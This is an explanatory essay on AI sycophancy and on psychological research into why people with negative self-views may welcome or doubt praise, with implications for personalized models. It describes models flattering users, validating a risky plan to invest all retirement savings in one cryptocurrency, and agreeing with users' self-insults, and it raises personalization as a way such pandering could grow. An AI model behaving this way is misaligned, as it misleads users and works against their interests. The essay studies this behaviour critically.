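# Individual differences in susceptibility to AI flattery and what they imply for personalization

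## What is AI flattery, and why might people differ in their response to it?

AI sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose two people show a chatbot the same mediocre essay, each as their own work, and it tells both that the essay is brilliant. The praise is equally wrong each time, but it may affect them differently if one thinks she writes well and the other has believed for years that he writes badly. She may take it as confirmation of what she already believed. He may be briefly pleased and then decide that the chatbot praises everybody, or he may look for a harsher critic. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to evaluations that conflict with their opinion of themselves, though mostly evaluations from other people. Research on AI sycophancy is much newer, and it began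 with how models behave and only later considered differences between users.

### Flattery without a flatterer

Flattery is praise that is insincere or exceeds what the person merits. When the flatterer is human, people usually focus on the insincerity. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, argue that flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions. On their account, a flatterer who gives a true compliment is still flattering, because he would have given a false one if it had served him better. Flattery is one form of ingratiation, which is behaviour meant to win another person's liking and can also include agreement or favours.

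Both ideas depend on the flatterer's motive, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has the right kind. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace AI sycophancy to training data, optimization objectives and design choices, and deny that it involves the calculated self-interest of a courtier. If they are right, the definition has to rest on merit when applied to AI, so praise from a model is flattery when it is more than the work or the person deserves.

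That leaves the problem of saying how much praise somebody deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to compute it. They give the user's contribution a quality score V between 0 and 1, and they give the user an expected ability E on the same scale. The praise that the situation warrants is then

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁ · (V − E))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within bounds, and α, β₀ and β₁ are numbers that the researchers fit to human judgments of which praise was excessive. With β₁ positive, people who do better than expected warrant more praise. If P is the amount of praise in the response, the excess is max(0, P − W). The calculation runs separately for praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), of the process ("you thought this through carefully") and of the outcome ("that's a strong argument"), and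 a weighted sum gives the final score. An essay of quality 0.5 from a schoolchild with an expected ability of 0.3 warrants more praise than the same essay from a journalist with an expected ability of 0.8, so "brilliant" is the greater exaggeration when the journalist hears it.

The formula has no term for what users think of themselves. If the two essay writers are equally able, it assigns them the same amount of excess praise, however the praise affects them. The max(0, …) also gives a perfect score of zero to any response with too little praise, even one that runs down a capable writer. That is reasonable in a measure of excessive praise, but it means the measure can detect only one of the two ways a model might pander to somebody. Vennemeyer and colleagues flagged excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

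### Praise, agreement and endorsement

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) gave an early and influential definition of sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, which did not mention praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, widened the idea to social sycophancy, which is directed at the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than at factual claims. This section separates three forms of sycophancy: praise of the person, agreement with what the person says, and endorsement of what the person does. Psychology gives different reasons to expect people to like or dislike each of them.

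Praise and agreement can easily occur separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement as sycophantic when a model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise give a different answer. It defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the user's claim is correct. A chatbot can tell a student that she reasons beautifully but that her answer is wrong, or accept a wrong answer without praising her.

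Endorsement of conduct is easier to confuse with agreement. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), for instance, classes both agreement with a person's views and agreement with their conduct as validation. In most conversations the distinction matters little, because people who describe what they did tend to defend it. It matters more when users criticise themselves. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but approves of their action, and it contains no praise in the strict sense.

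If a user writes "I am stupid", praise ("you are obviously very bright") contradicts her, while agreement confirms the insult. Endorsement depends on what she plans to do. If she adds that she is therefore dropping out of her course, a chatbot that supports the decision also implicitly accepts that she is stupid.

Researchers disagree about which of these replies is sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value that people derive from their self-image. Preserving face means affirming the person's *desired* self-image or avoiding anything that would challenge it. Few people want to look stupid, so under this definition the flattering contradiction is sycophantic and the agreement looks more like an attack.

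Other work classifies agreement with a user's negative beliefs about themselves or their future as sycophancy. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI models as emotional companions, includes a user who writes "I'm destined to be alone forever". It classifies a reply that the user probably will be alone as sycophantic and ranks it below both a preachy reply and a cold, factual one. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI safety in conversations about eating disorders, places sycophantic agreement with a user's distorted self-belief in its high-risk class. Du and colleagues also count it as sycophancy when an AI tells a user they are probably right that a failed exam has ruined their whole future.

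The broader usage seems preferable. If sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, then both replies to "I am stupid" can qualify, and a model can be sycophantic while insulting the user. A definition that rules this out would hide the cases in which users might differ most. But the broad usage needs a limit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy and still be beneficial. A chatbot that agrees with an accurate self-criticism ("this paragraph is muddled") is giving correct feedback.

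### Self-views and two theories about praise

A self-view is a belief about oneself. It can be specific ("I am bad at maths") or global ("I am worthless"), and self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of themselves. The two can differ, since many people with high self-esteem are sure they cannot write, and someone with low self-esteem may know that his essays are good. Kwang and Swann (2010) therefore argue in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* that a fair test has to compare feedback with the self-view it concerns. Praise of an essay concerns the writer's beliefs about his writing, while "You are a remarkable person" concerns his self-esteem. A researcher who measured only self-esteem and then praised people's essays could easily find no link between self-esteem and their reactions, and would learn little from that result.

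Psychologists have proposed two motives that bear on the essay writers. Self-enhancement is the motive to receive favourable evaluations, whatever one's self-view. Self-verification is the motive to receive evaluations that confirm one's self-view, even a negative one. Ashokkumar and Swann, in *The Saboteur Within*, introduce this less intuitive motive through the memoirist Tara Westover, who wrote of a professor's approval: "Praise was a poison to me; I choked on it." They argue that a stable self-view helps people predict how others will behave and know how to act towards them. Praise that contradicts the self-view puts it in doubt, even if the praise is pleasant.

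The table gives what each theory predicts about which evaluations people will prefer.

| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive self-view** | Both theories: welcome | Both theories: unwelcome |
| **Negative self-view** | Self-enhancement: welcome. Self-verification: unwelcome | Self-enhancement: unwelcome. Self-verification: welcome |

The theories differ only in the bottom row. A researcher cannot tell which motive is at work from confident people's liking for praise, however many of them take part, because praise satisfies both motives. For the same reason, the first essay writer's pleasure at the word "brilliant" is no evidence of how the other writer will feel.

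The table simplifies by sorting evaluations only into positive and negative. Self-verification depends on how well an evaluation matches a person's self-view, and an evaluation can be too positive even for someone whose self-view is already positive. A person who thinks her essay is decent may find "brilliant" hard to reconcile with her own opinion, and in that case the theories' predictions differ in the top row too.

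People's desire for criticism is also limited by rejection risk, the chance that a negative evaluation signals the end of the relationship. Kwang and Swann reason that people need lasting relationships to keep receiving evaluations that confirm their self-views, so they should avoid even an accurate critic who seems about to leave. We can only infer how this applies to chatbots. A chatbot does not usually end contact with its user, and if users see it that way, the theory suggests they would fear its criticism less than a new acquaintance's. But the theory concerns relationships between people, and some users may not think a chatbot's opinion can confirm anything about them.

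### Enjoying flattery, believing it and acting on it

Susceptibility to flattery can be understood as how much flattery changes a person's feelings, beliefs or choices, which don't always change together. The doubtful essay writer might enjoy the word "brilliant" without believing it. He might come to believe it and feel uneasy, because people will now expect more of him. Or he might neither enjoy it nor believe it, but still come back the next evening because an encouraging chatbot makes it easier to keep writing.

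Psychologists have long distinguished between how people feel about feedback and whether they believe it. *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) tested the hypothesis that feelings about feedback follow self-enhancement while beliefs about it follow self-consistency, the older idea that people want predictable treatment from others. If so, one person could fit both theories, liking the praise but trusting the critic. Kwang and Swann therefore separate emotional reactions from judgments of accuracy, and both from behaviour and the kind of feedback people seek.

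Philosophers have noticed a similar split. Eylon and Heyd hold that flattery normally works only if its target takes it for an honest compliment, but they allow that someone can see through it and still be flattered, for instance by being thought worth flattering. They also describe powerful people who have met so many flatterers that they can no longer accept any compliment. These people distrust the speaker's motives. The doubtful essay writer may also become unable to accept compliments, even if he grants that the chatbot has no motive, because he thinks its praise is mistaken. Disbelief is therefore not always a sign of good judgment, since someone who discounts all praise rejects deserved compliments along with flattery.

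Susceptibility to AI flattery is hard to measure because different measurements capture different kinds of it. A thumbs-up given straight after a reply probably reflects enjoyment more than considered belief. Whether a user sends an essay the AI praised to a publisher depends partly on belief, and return visits may reflect habit or convenience as much as any effect of the praise. Someone who looks resistant to flattery on one measure may look quite susceptible on another.

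### Moderators and personalization

A moderator is a trait or condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. If praise lifts some writers' moods by two points and others' by one, depending on how they see themselves, then self-view moderates the effect of praise. A trait can also predict ratings without moderating anything, as when gloomy people rate every reply, kind or harsh, one point lower than other people do. So a study that only adjusts its results for self-esteem has not tested whether people with low self-esteem respond to flattery differently.

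Kwang and Swann frame the contest between the two theories in these terms, and a small equation makes it easier to follow:

liking = a + b·E + c·S + d·(E × S)

Here E is 1 for praise and 0 for criticism, and S is the person's self-view, which is zero if neutral and below zero if negative. The advantage of praise over criticism is b + d·S. Self-enhancement implies that b is positive. Self-verification implies that d is positive, so the preference for praise grows as self-view becomes more positive. Both can be true of the same people, in which case only those with a self-view below −b/d prefer criticism. If b is large compared with d, there may be no such people, and everyone would then prefer praise to varying degrees.

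Kwang and Swann count even this weaker pattern as support for self-verification, which seems fair as a test of whether the motive exists. But which pattern holds matters a great deal for predicting what an AI model might learn, because wanting less praise is different from wanting criticism. A model that adapted to the weaker pattern would flatter some users less than others, but the pattern would not lead it to disparage anyone.

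Personalization means adapting a model's responses to an individual through training, memory, a stored profile or settings. Du and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that sycophancy does more harm the more closely it fits the user. In their example, someone plans to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. Telling him "that's a great idea" would be harmful, and adding that his expertise in finance makes it a great idea would be worse. Their examples of tailored sycophancy are all flattering. The psychology raises the possibility that a model could also tailor criticism to what a user already believes about himself. A user who thinks he is stupid, for example, might find it credible when the model agrees.

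Such a model could arise without anyone designing it for the purpose. In preference learning, developers train a model on people's ratings of responses or choices between them, often using a reward model, which scores responses by how much it predicts people will prefer them. If developers pool everybody's choices, both essay writers get a model with the same learned tendencies. If the system learns from each person separately, the confident writer's choices will probably teach it to praise her. What it learns from the doubtful writer could depend on whether it records his pleasure at the first compliment or his later choice of a critic.

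## Do people who think badly of themselves reject praise?

Many people who think badly of themselves do reject praise, but usually after enjoying it first, and not on every subject. Psychologists have mostly studied this by giving students made-up evaluations of their personality or social skills, then recording how the students felt, whether they believed the evaluation, or whom they chose to meet next. The results differ noticeably depending on which of these was measured.

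### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) let people choose between interacting with an evaluator who had formed a favourable impression of them and one who had formed an unfavourable impression. People with positive self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator, and people with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one.

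Participants who chose to meet a critic rather than an admirer might have preferred to meet neither. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) describes another 1992 study that added a third option, taking part in an unrelated experiment. Students with symptoms of depression still preferred the critic, and they preferred the unrelated experiment to meeting the admirer, so at least some people actively avoid praise.

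The participants in *Why People Self-Verify* thought aloud into a tape recorder while choosing between an admirer and a critic. Those with negative self-views often liked the favourable evaluation at first. One of them then wondered whether it was correct, and concluded that the critic "seems to know more about me". Another said the critic's description was close to their own view of themselves "from experience". The researchers concluded that people with negative self-views chose critics mainly because the critics seemed right about them, while people with positive self-views chose admirers partly for that reason and partly because they enjoyed the praise.

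The recordings are good evidence of the order in which people had these thoughts, but weaker evidence of why they chose as they did. The reasons people give while deciding may not determine their choice, and psychologists still dispute whether a wish for confirmation explains it.

### Pleasure first, doubt afterwards

Ashokkumar and Swann explain the change of heart as a sequence of mental steps. A person first recognises that an evaluation is favourable, and this alone makes it attractive. The person then compares it with what they believe about themselves, which takes longer because they have to recall those beliefs. If the evaluation fits, it stays attractive. If it doesn't, they begin to doubt it and may come to prefer one that fits better, even if it is unpleasant. The essay writer who thinks he writes badly might be delighted with "brilliant" at first, then doubt it when he remembers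 his low opinion of his last three essays.

If this is right, people who have no chance to make the comparison should choose the admirer whatever they think of themselves. Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990. They made people choose between the evaluators in a hurry in one experiment, and while rehearsing a phone number in another. Under either condition, even people with negative self-views picked the favourable evaluator. They picked the critic only when they had the time and attention to think. Hixon and Swann (1993) take this as evidence that people must consult their self-view before they can choose someone who shares it.

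Unlike the tape recordings, these experiments can show that hurry affects people's choices, because the experimenters imposed the hurry and the choices changed with it. The results also count against the simpler explanation that people with low self-esteem have just learned to dislike praise, since a learned dislike should take effect quickly. But the experiments don't establish which step the hurry interrupted. Distracted people may never have consulted their self-views, or they may have noticed the mismatch and fallen back on the choice that most people would consider normal.

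Participants in these experiments did not rate chatbots. If the effect carries over to chatbots, users with negative self-views would differ from other users only in choices they had thought about, not in quick ratings.

### Pleasant but unconvincing

The think-aloud study recorded liking and doubt in people's own words, while the *Crossfire* experiment of 1987 measured both with questionnaires. Swann and colleagues recruited 106 undergraduates who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a test of social self-esteem, and dropped five who became suspicious. Each student read aloud from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation that the researchers had prepared beforehand. It described the student either as socially self-confident and at ease with strangers,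 or as anxious and doubtful of their social competence.

The table gives the students' average ratings. Higher numbers mean a more accurate evaluation, a better mood or a more likeable evaluator.

| | Positive self-view, praised | Positive self-view, criticised | Negative self-view, praised | Negative self-view, criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the evaluation (5 to 45)** | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
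| **Mood (0 to 89)** | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| **Liking for the evaluator** | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

Praise left both groups in a better mood than criticism did, and the size of the benefit didn't differ reliably between them. But students with negative self-views thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, and the critic more competent than the person who praised them. They rated the praise 20.6 for accuracy on a scale whose midpoint is 25, which suggests that they doubted it but didn't reject it outright.

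The bottom row shows that students with negative self-views liked the admirer exactly as much as confident students did. The groups differed in how they felt about the critic, whom the confident students disliked more. In the previous section's equation, d is positive, but b is large enough that both groups prefer praise.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The students with "negative" self-views averaged 46 on a test that runs from 16 to 80, only two points below the midpoint. They were lukewarm about their social skills, and people who despise themselves might react differently. The feelings also faded quickly. When students rated their mood straight after reading the evaluation, their ratings were about 15 points higher after praise than after criticism. When they answered the questions about accuracy first, the gap was only 5 points. Feelings also faded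 among the confident students, who had no reason to doubt the praise, so the fading is weak evidence that doubt spoils the pleasure of praise, even though the account of successive steps might suggest that it does.

An earlier field study found the opposite. In 1984, Moreland and Sweeney asked students about their midterm marks, and those with low self-esteem generally thought good marks described them better than bad ones. Swann and colleagues reply that Moreland and Sweeney split the class at the median, and because most college students have fairly high self-esteem, many in the "low" half probably thought well of themselves. Their objection is plausible, though a milder version of it applies to their own lukewarm participants.

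### Praise for strengths, criticism for weaknesses

One person can have both positive and negative self-views, though the studies so far have classed each participant as having one or the other. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, first asked 486 undergraduates to rate themselves on five attributes: intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. Of the students in the lowest tenth for self-esteem, 80% considered themselves above average on at least one attribute. Of those in the highest tenth, 65% considered themselves below average on at least one.

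The researchers then used a computer as the evaluator to study which feedback people ask for. They told 43 women that a new program would analyse their personalities. The experimenter typed in each woman's questionnaire answers, and the computer appeared to process them before printing further questions that the researchers had written in advance. Each woman ranked the five attributes by how much she wanted to hear about them. She also chose two of six questions about each attribute. Three of the six invited good news ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited bad news.

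The main analysis covered the 20 women who rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another. When they ranked the attributes they wanted to hear about, half put their best first and only 5% put their worst first. Women with low self-esteem also wanted to hear about their best attribute more than their worst. The women chose an average of 1.30 questions seeking favourable answers about their best attribute and 0.70 seeking unfavourable ones. For their worst attribute, the averages were 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable. Overall self-esteem had no detectable effect on which questions they chose.

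People who think badly of themselves therefore don't reject every compliment. A woman who thinks she is clever but hopeless at sport wants to hear that she is clever, whatever she thinks of herself overall. The evidence that people prefer bad news about their worst attribute is weaker. That preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it disappeared when the researchers included every participant, many of whom had no attribute they considered bad. People might also ask about their biggest problem at sport because they want to improve.

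The women expected a computer to answer, which the researchers saw as a possible weakness of the study because people might readily ask a computer for criticism they would avoid asking a friend for. They therefore repeated the study with 48 pairs of college roommates and found the same pattern. The computer study measured what feedback people requested from a machine, so it doesn't show how they respond to a chatbot that volunteers praise.

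A third study again tested whose company people prefer, with 26 students who each had one clear strength and one clear weakness. They read evaluations that supposedly came from three people they had just met. One praised their strength, one criticised their weakness and one praised their weakness. About 85% preferred the person who praised their strength to either of the others. Between the other two, 16 of the 26 students (61.5%) preferred the critic, which is not far from an even split. The evidence that people welcome praise they agree with is considerably better than the evidence that they prefer criticism to praise they disagree with.

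### Depression

Mild self-doubt may not be enough to produce a strong preference for criticism. Giesler and colleagues studied 28 people with major depression, identified through a structured clinical interview, 25 people with low self-esteem but no depression, and 20 with high self-esteem. They told each participant that two graduate students were preparing personality profiles from the participant's questionnaires, but that there would be time to read only one. Participants chose between the profiles using short summaries, which were the same for everyone. One summary described a well-adjusted, self-confident and happy person, and the other described an unhappy, unconfident person who was uncomfortable around others.

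Participants chose a profile and then rated each one from 1 to 11.

| | Chose the negative profile | Wish to read: positive, negative | Accuracy of summary: positive, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High self-esteem** | 25% | 9.4, 8.4 | 9.7, 2.5 |
| **Low self-esteem, not depressed** | 64% | 8.2, 8.6 | 6.6, 6.5 |
| **Depressed** | 82% | 7.9, 9.9 | 5.7, 7.9 |

The percentages make the groups look further apart than the ratings do. Everyone was quite keen to read both profiles, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority. The people with low self-esteem showed no reliable preference in their ratings, and their 64% was 16 people out of 25, which could easily happen by chance. Only the depressed group preferred the negative profile on both measures.

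Giesler and colleagues suggest that perceived accuracy explains why the depressed group chose differently from the low self-esteem group, even though their self-esteem scores were almost the same. People with low self-esteem found the summaries about equally accurate, while depressed people found the negative one more accurate. Choices also followed perceived accuracy within the low self-esteem group. All eleven people who thought the negative summary fitted better chose it, and eight of the eleven who thought the positive summary fitted better chose the positive one. This supports the idea that people go by fit instead of simply seeking insults. However, participants rated accuracy after they had chosen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice.

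A less troubling possible explanation for the 82% is that depressed people chose the negative summary because it was more accurate. It called the person unhappy, which depressed people generally are, and Giesler and colleagues accept that it may have described them better. The experiment can't distinguish between wanting an accurate description and wanting to be criticized.

Depressed people still had some interest in good news. Asked to rank the five attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each, they tended to put their better ones ahead of their worse ones. But only 36% put their best attribute first, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 58% of the high self-esteem group. Giesler and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people with negative self-views were pleased by favourable feedback and upset by unfavourable feedback, but then asked for more of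 the unfavourable kind.

### Blood pressure and facial expressions

All the evidence that praise feels good to people with low self-esteem comes from asking them, and they may say what they think they ought to feel. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, looked for reactions that are harder to control. They put 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard through a mock job interview. Partway through each student's speech, two interviewers began either smiling and nodding or frowning and shaking their heads. The interviewers then interrupted with praise or criticism, and kept smiling or frowning through the question session that followed.

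As in the older studies, students said they felt worse after criticism, whatever their self-esteem. But during the question session, their blood pressure tended to rise more after criticism if they had high self-esteem, and more after praise if they had low self-esteem. Self-esteem significantly changed the effect of the feedback (p = 0.017), but the difference between praise and criticism among students with low self-esteem, which matters most here, was only marginally significant.

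The researchers also had observers rate the Berkeley students' expressions and posture on silent video. Students with high self-esteem looked much unhappier after criticism than after praise, while those with low self-esteem looked about the same after either, and if anything slightly happier after praise. Ashokkumar and Swann later summarised the experiments as showing that praise made people with negative self-views feel "threatened". That goes further than the data, because the students with low self-esteem reacted less to criticism on video and showed no sign of distress at praise, and blood pressure can rise for reasons other than distress.

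Ayduk and colleagues also gave the Harvard students ten minutes to make a collage, which six professional artists then judged for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise. The researchers suggest that unexpected praise takes mental effort that people could otherwise put into the task. This is one of the few results in which praise appears to have put people with low self-esteem at a disadvantage they hadn't chosen, though it comes from 68 students and a single task.

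Ayduk and colleagues argue that their results show self-verification happening quickly, which would count against the idea that doubt takes time. But the results conflict with that idea less than this suggests, because the clear result for blood pressure came in the question session, minutes after the first feedback, and the corresponding result during the speech was not statistically significant.

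### Marriage and courtship

Outside the laboratory, people have months or years to think about what others say of them, so doubt should have time to develop. In 1994 Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon asked married people to rate themselves and their spouses on qualities such as intelligence, and to rate their relationships. Ashokkumar and Swann report that people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them. Among dating couples, even people with negative self-views preferred partners who thought well of them.

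Ashokkumar and Swann attribute the difference to the risk of rejection, arguing that people want approval until the relationship feels secure and only then want to be known. This fits the couples' answers, but a survey cannot show that marriage causes the change. Married and dating people differ in many ways, and commitment might also influence praise. For example, someone who senses that their spouse is becoming less committed might compliment them more. A later study found that people whose partners did not share their negative self-views were especially likely to divorce. This makes the pattern look more serious but does not establish its cause.

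In 2017 Kille and colleagues also studied compliments between partners. People with negative self-views played down their partners' compliments and explained that the compliments didn't match how they saw themselves. But when they thought about a compliment in concrete terms, they were as gratified as people with high self-esteem. Vázquez and colleagues found a similar reaction in 2018, when people who received overly positive feedback about a group identity disparaged whoever had given it.

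Both studies extend the older findings to new settings rather than repeating the original experiments. Swann (1997) reported more than a dozen replications of the basic preference for evaluators who share one's self-view, from different laboratories and with different methods. Direct replications since 2015, successful or failed, are harder to find. This gap matters because several of the experiments relied on a few dozen students, and Swann was an author of all the main ones described here except the job interviews. The two experiments on hurry and distraction most need a large replication, because only they tested whether doubt about praise depends on having time to think. The other studies show that people can like praise and still doubt it.

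## How strong is the preference for confirming feedback, and what explains it?

People prefer feedback that confirms how they see themselves, but the preference is modest on average, and psychologists disagree about whether people want such feedback or simply find it believable. The averages come from a 2010 meta-analysis by Kwang and Swann, which pooled the results of many studies. Kwang and Swann were responding to the claim that self-enhancement is the dominant motive and routinely overrides the others. Prominent reviewers had supported that claim with a single 1993 article by the psychologist Constantine Sedikides. Five of its six studies did not measure what participants already thought of themselves, and the sixth found self-enhancement and the desire for confirmation about equally strong.

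### The pooled results

Kwang and Swann searched databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for missing studies. They kept studies that measured people's self-views and reported enough data to calculate an effect for each motive. They scored self-enhancement by how much better participants in general responded to positive feedback than to negative feedback. They scored self-verification by how much larger that difference was among people with more positive self-views. Both scores are correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect correlation, and the averages give more weight to larger studies.

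| What the studies measured | Studies | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs about the feedback** | 38 | .30 | .18 |
| **Feelings** | 25 | .13 | .29 |
| **Feedback seeking** | 19 | .25 | .22 |
| **Relationship quality, low rejection risk** | 5 | .19 | .05 |
| **Relationship quality, high rejection risk** | 10 | .08 | .31 |

The first two rows fit the *Crossfire* experiment, in which praise cheered up students who doubted it. But "beliefs" is a broad category that includes how people explain their successes and what they remember of an evaluation. Judgments of accuracy are the closest measure of whether somebody believes praise, and for these the two correlations were almost the same (.33 for self-verification and .31 for self-enhancement). Results also varied within "feelings", where self-views made almost no difference to general mood (.05) but a moderate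 difference to how attractive people found the evaluator (.35).

Kwang and Swann report that self-verification was significantly stronger than self-enhancement in feedback seeking, but the gap between the two effects (.25 and .22) is not reliable. Their test treats the 1,624 participants as the sample, even though they are averaging the results of 19 studies. The gap between the motives had a standard deviation of .25 across studies, so the average gap over 19 studies has a standard error of about .06, which is twice the size of the gap. By the same calculation, the gap in feelings is about three standard errors, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

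### Exclusions and authorship

Swann founded self-verification theory, and his review with Kwang left some studies out of the final averages. Most of the reasons are sensible. For instance, some studies gave nobody any criticism, and others measured one self-view but gave feedback about something else. The analysis of beliefs also omits Moreland and Sweeney's study of midterm marks, which went against self-verification. That study adjusted its results for the marks students expected, and Kwang and Swann argue that self-views work through those expectations, so the adjustment removes their influence.

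The exclusions raised the self-verification score for beliefs from .25 to .30 and the self-enhancement score for feedback seeking from .19 to .22. They mattered most for relationships with low rejection risk, where the scores had been nearly equal, at .17 for self-verification and .15 for self-enhancement. Much of that change comes from dropping one survey of 265 people, which measured whether people thought their spouses confirmed their self-views, not whether the spouses actually did.

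Swann was also an author of ten of the 19 feedback-seeking studies. Recalculating the averages from the review's list gives a self-verification score of .23 for his ten and .26 for the other nine, so the effect does not depend on his laboratory. The self-enhancement score, however, is .05 in his studies and .37 in the others. Other researchers have found that self-views matter about as much as Swann says, but that people in general like praise a good deal more than his participants did.

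Some of that difference may come from the methods. Seven of Swann's ten studies recorded a choice, while five of the other nine asked people to rate how much they wanted each kind of feedback. Across all 19 studies, self-verification was stronger than self-enhancement when people chose which feedback to see (.32 against .18) and slightly stronger when they chose an evaluator (.17 against .13), but self-enhancement was stronger in ratings (.41 against .27). Someone who would like to read both evaluations can say so in a rating, but has to give one up in a choice and may keep the one that seems more informative.

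### A preference that need not favour criticism

A self-verification score measures an interaction, the d in the earlier equation. It can be above zero even if nobody, including people with low self-esteem, prefers criticism. Suppose people with high self-esteem rate praise 6 and criticism 2, while people with low self-esteem rate them 5 and 3. Both groups prefer praise, but by 4 points in the first and 2 points in the second, and that difference is an interaction.

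With two groups of equal size, people with low self-esteem prefer criticism only if the self-verification effect is larger than the self-enhancement effect. In the numbers above, the average advantage of praise is 3 points, which is the self-enhancement effect, and each group lies 1 point from that average, which is the self-verification effect. The advantage of praise in the low self-esteem group is therefore 3 − 1 = 2. If that group had instead rated praise 3 and criticism 5, the average advantage would be 1, each group would lie 3 points from it, and the low group's advantage would be 1 − 3 = −2.

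This gives only a rough way to read the table, because the averages mix studies of different designs. On feelings, where self-enhancement is more than twice as large, people with low self-esteem still feel better after praise. On feedback seeking as a whole, they are close to indifferent. The average suggests a real preference for unfavourable feedback only when they choose which feedback to see.

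Kwang and Swann score the theory this way partly because even people with positive self-views can find praise excessive. In the 1994 study of married couples, such people were less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely positively. But this scoring makes the main correlation a poor measure of how many people would rather hear something bad about themselves.

### When criticism might mean rejection

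The last two rows of the table are the main evidence that rejection risk limits self-verification. Kwang and Swann had no measurements of the risk, so they assigned studies to the two rows by judgment. The high-risk row includes dating couples, because either partner can easily leave, and marriages in which researchers had asked about a person's overall worth or about qualities a marriage can hardly do without, such as warmth. The low-risk row includes marriages in which researchers had asked about more dispensable qualities, such as intelligence or athletic ability. Two samples of couples appear in both rows, once for their general self-views and once for their specific ones.

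The reasoning is plausible, but another psychologist might have sorted the studies differently, and there are only five. Two laboratory experiments by Rudich and Vallacher (1999) provide more direct evidence. In the first, 47 people chose an evaluator to meet, and the self-verification score was .36 and the self-enhancement score .06. In the second, with 50 people, the critic also seemed likely to reject them. Self-enhancement rose to .60 and self-verification fell to −.62, so the people with the worst opinion of themselves were the most eager to meet the admirer. Kwang and Swann excluded the second experiment from their averages because a critic who rejects someone cannot keep confirming that person's self-view, but they rely on it to argue that the boundary exists.

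### What the correlation means for one person

In a study where people choose between an admirer and a critic, the self-verification score is the correlation between self-view and choice. A correlation of .25 means that self-views account for about 6% of the variation in choices (.25² ≈ .06). Suppose half the people have high self-esteem and half have low, and half of all choices go to the admirer. About 62% of the high group would then choose the admirer, compared with 38% of the low group. Someone who knew only a person's self-esteem could guess their choice correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

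That example overstates how well self-esteem predicts the choice, because it assumes that praise and criticism are equally popular. If 70% of people chose the admirer, the same correlation would mean that about 81% of people with high self-esteem and 59% of people with low self-esteem did so. Since most people in both groups would choose praise, the best guess for everybody would be the admirer. Many of the studies also recruited people with especially high or low self-esteem, which tends to make correlations larger than they would be in the general population. Self-esteem can help researchers predict the average choice in a large group, but it is a weak guide to what an individual will choose.

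The review also casts doubt on much of the evidence for the opposite view. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so studies that never measured self-views may mostly have shown that confident people like praise, which fits both theories.

### The ugly duckling

These correlations don't explain why people seek criticism. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepts that people with negative self-views often choose critics but denies that they want their self-views confirmed. He imagines a duckling that believes it is ugly and longs to be a beautiful swan. Duckling A considers it beautiful, and Duckling B considers it ugly. If the duckling wants to learn about itself, it has no reason to consult A, whose opinion it believes is false. It goes to B, whose opinion is unwelcome but might be right, while still wishing that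 A were correct.

Gregg calls this "raison oblige" theory, a play on *noblesse oblige*. It holds that people are bound by reason to believe some things they would rather not believe and to reject others they would like to believe. On this account, depressed people can choose a critic without any special desire for criticism, just as an office worker can give up an evening to do paperwork without loving paperwork. The theory also accounts for the experiments on hurry, because telling a true evaluation from a false one takes thought, while telling a pleasant one from an unpleasant one takes hardly any. It also explains why people choose critics more consistently when they are certain of a negative self-view, since the surer they are, the more obviously wrong the praise seems to them.

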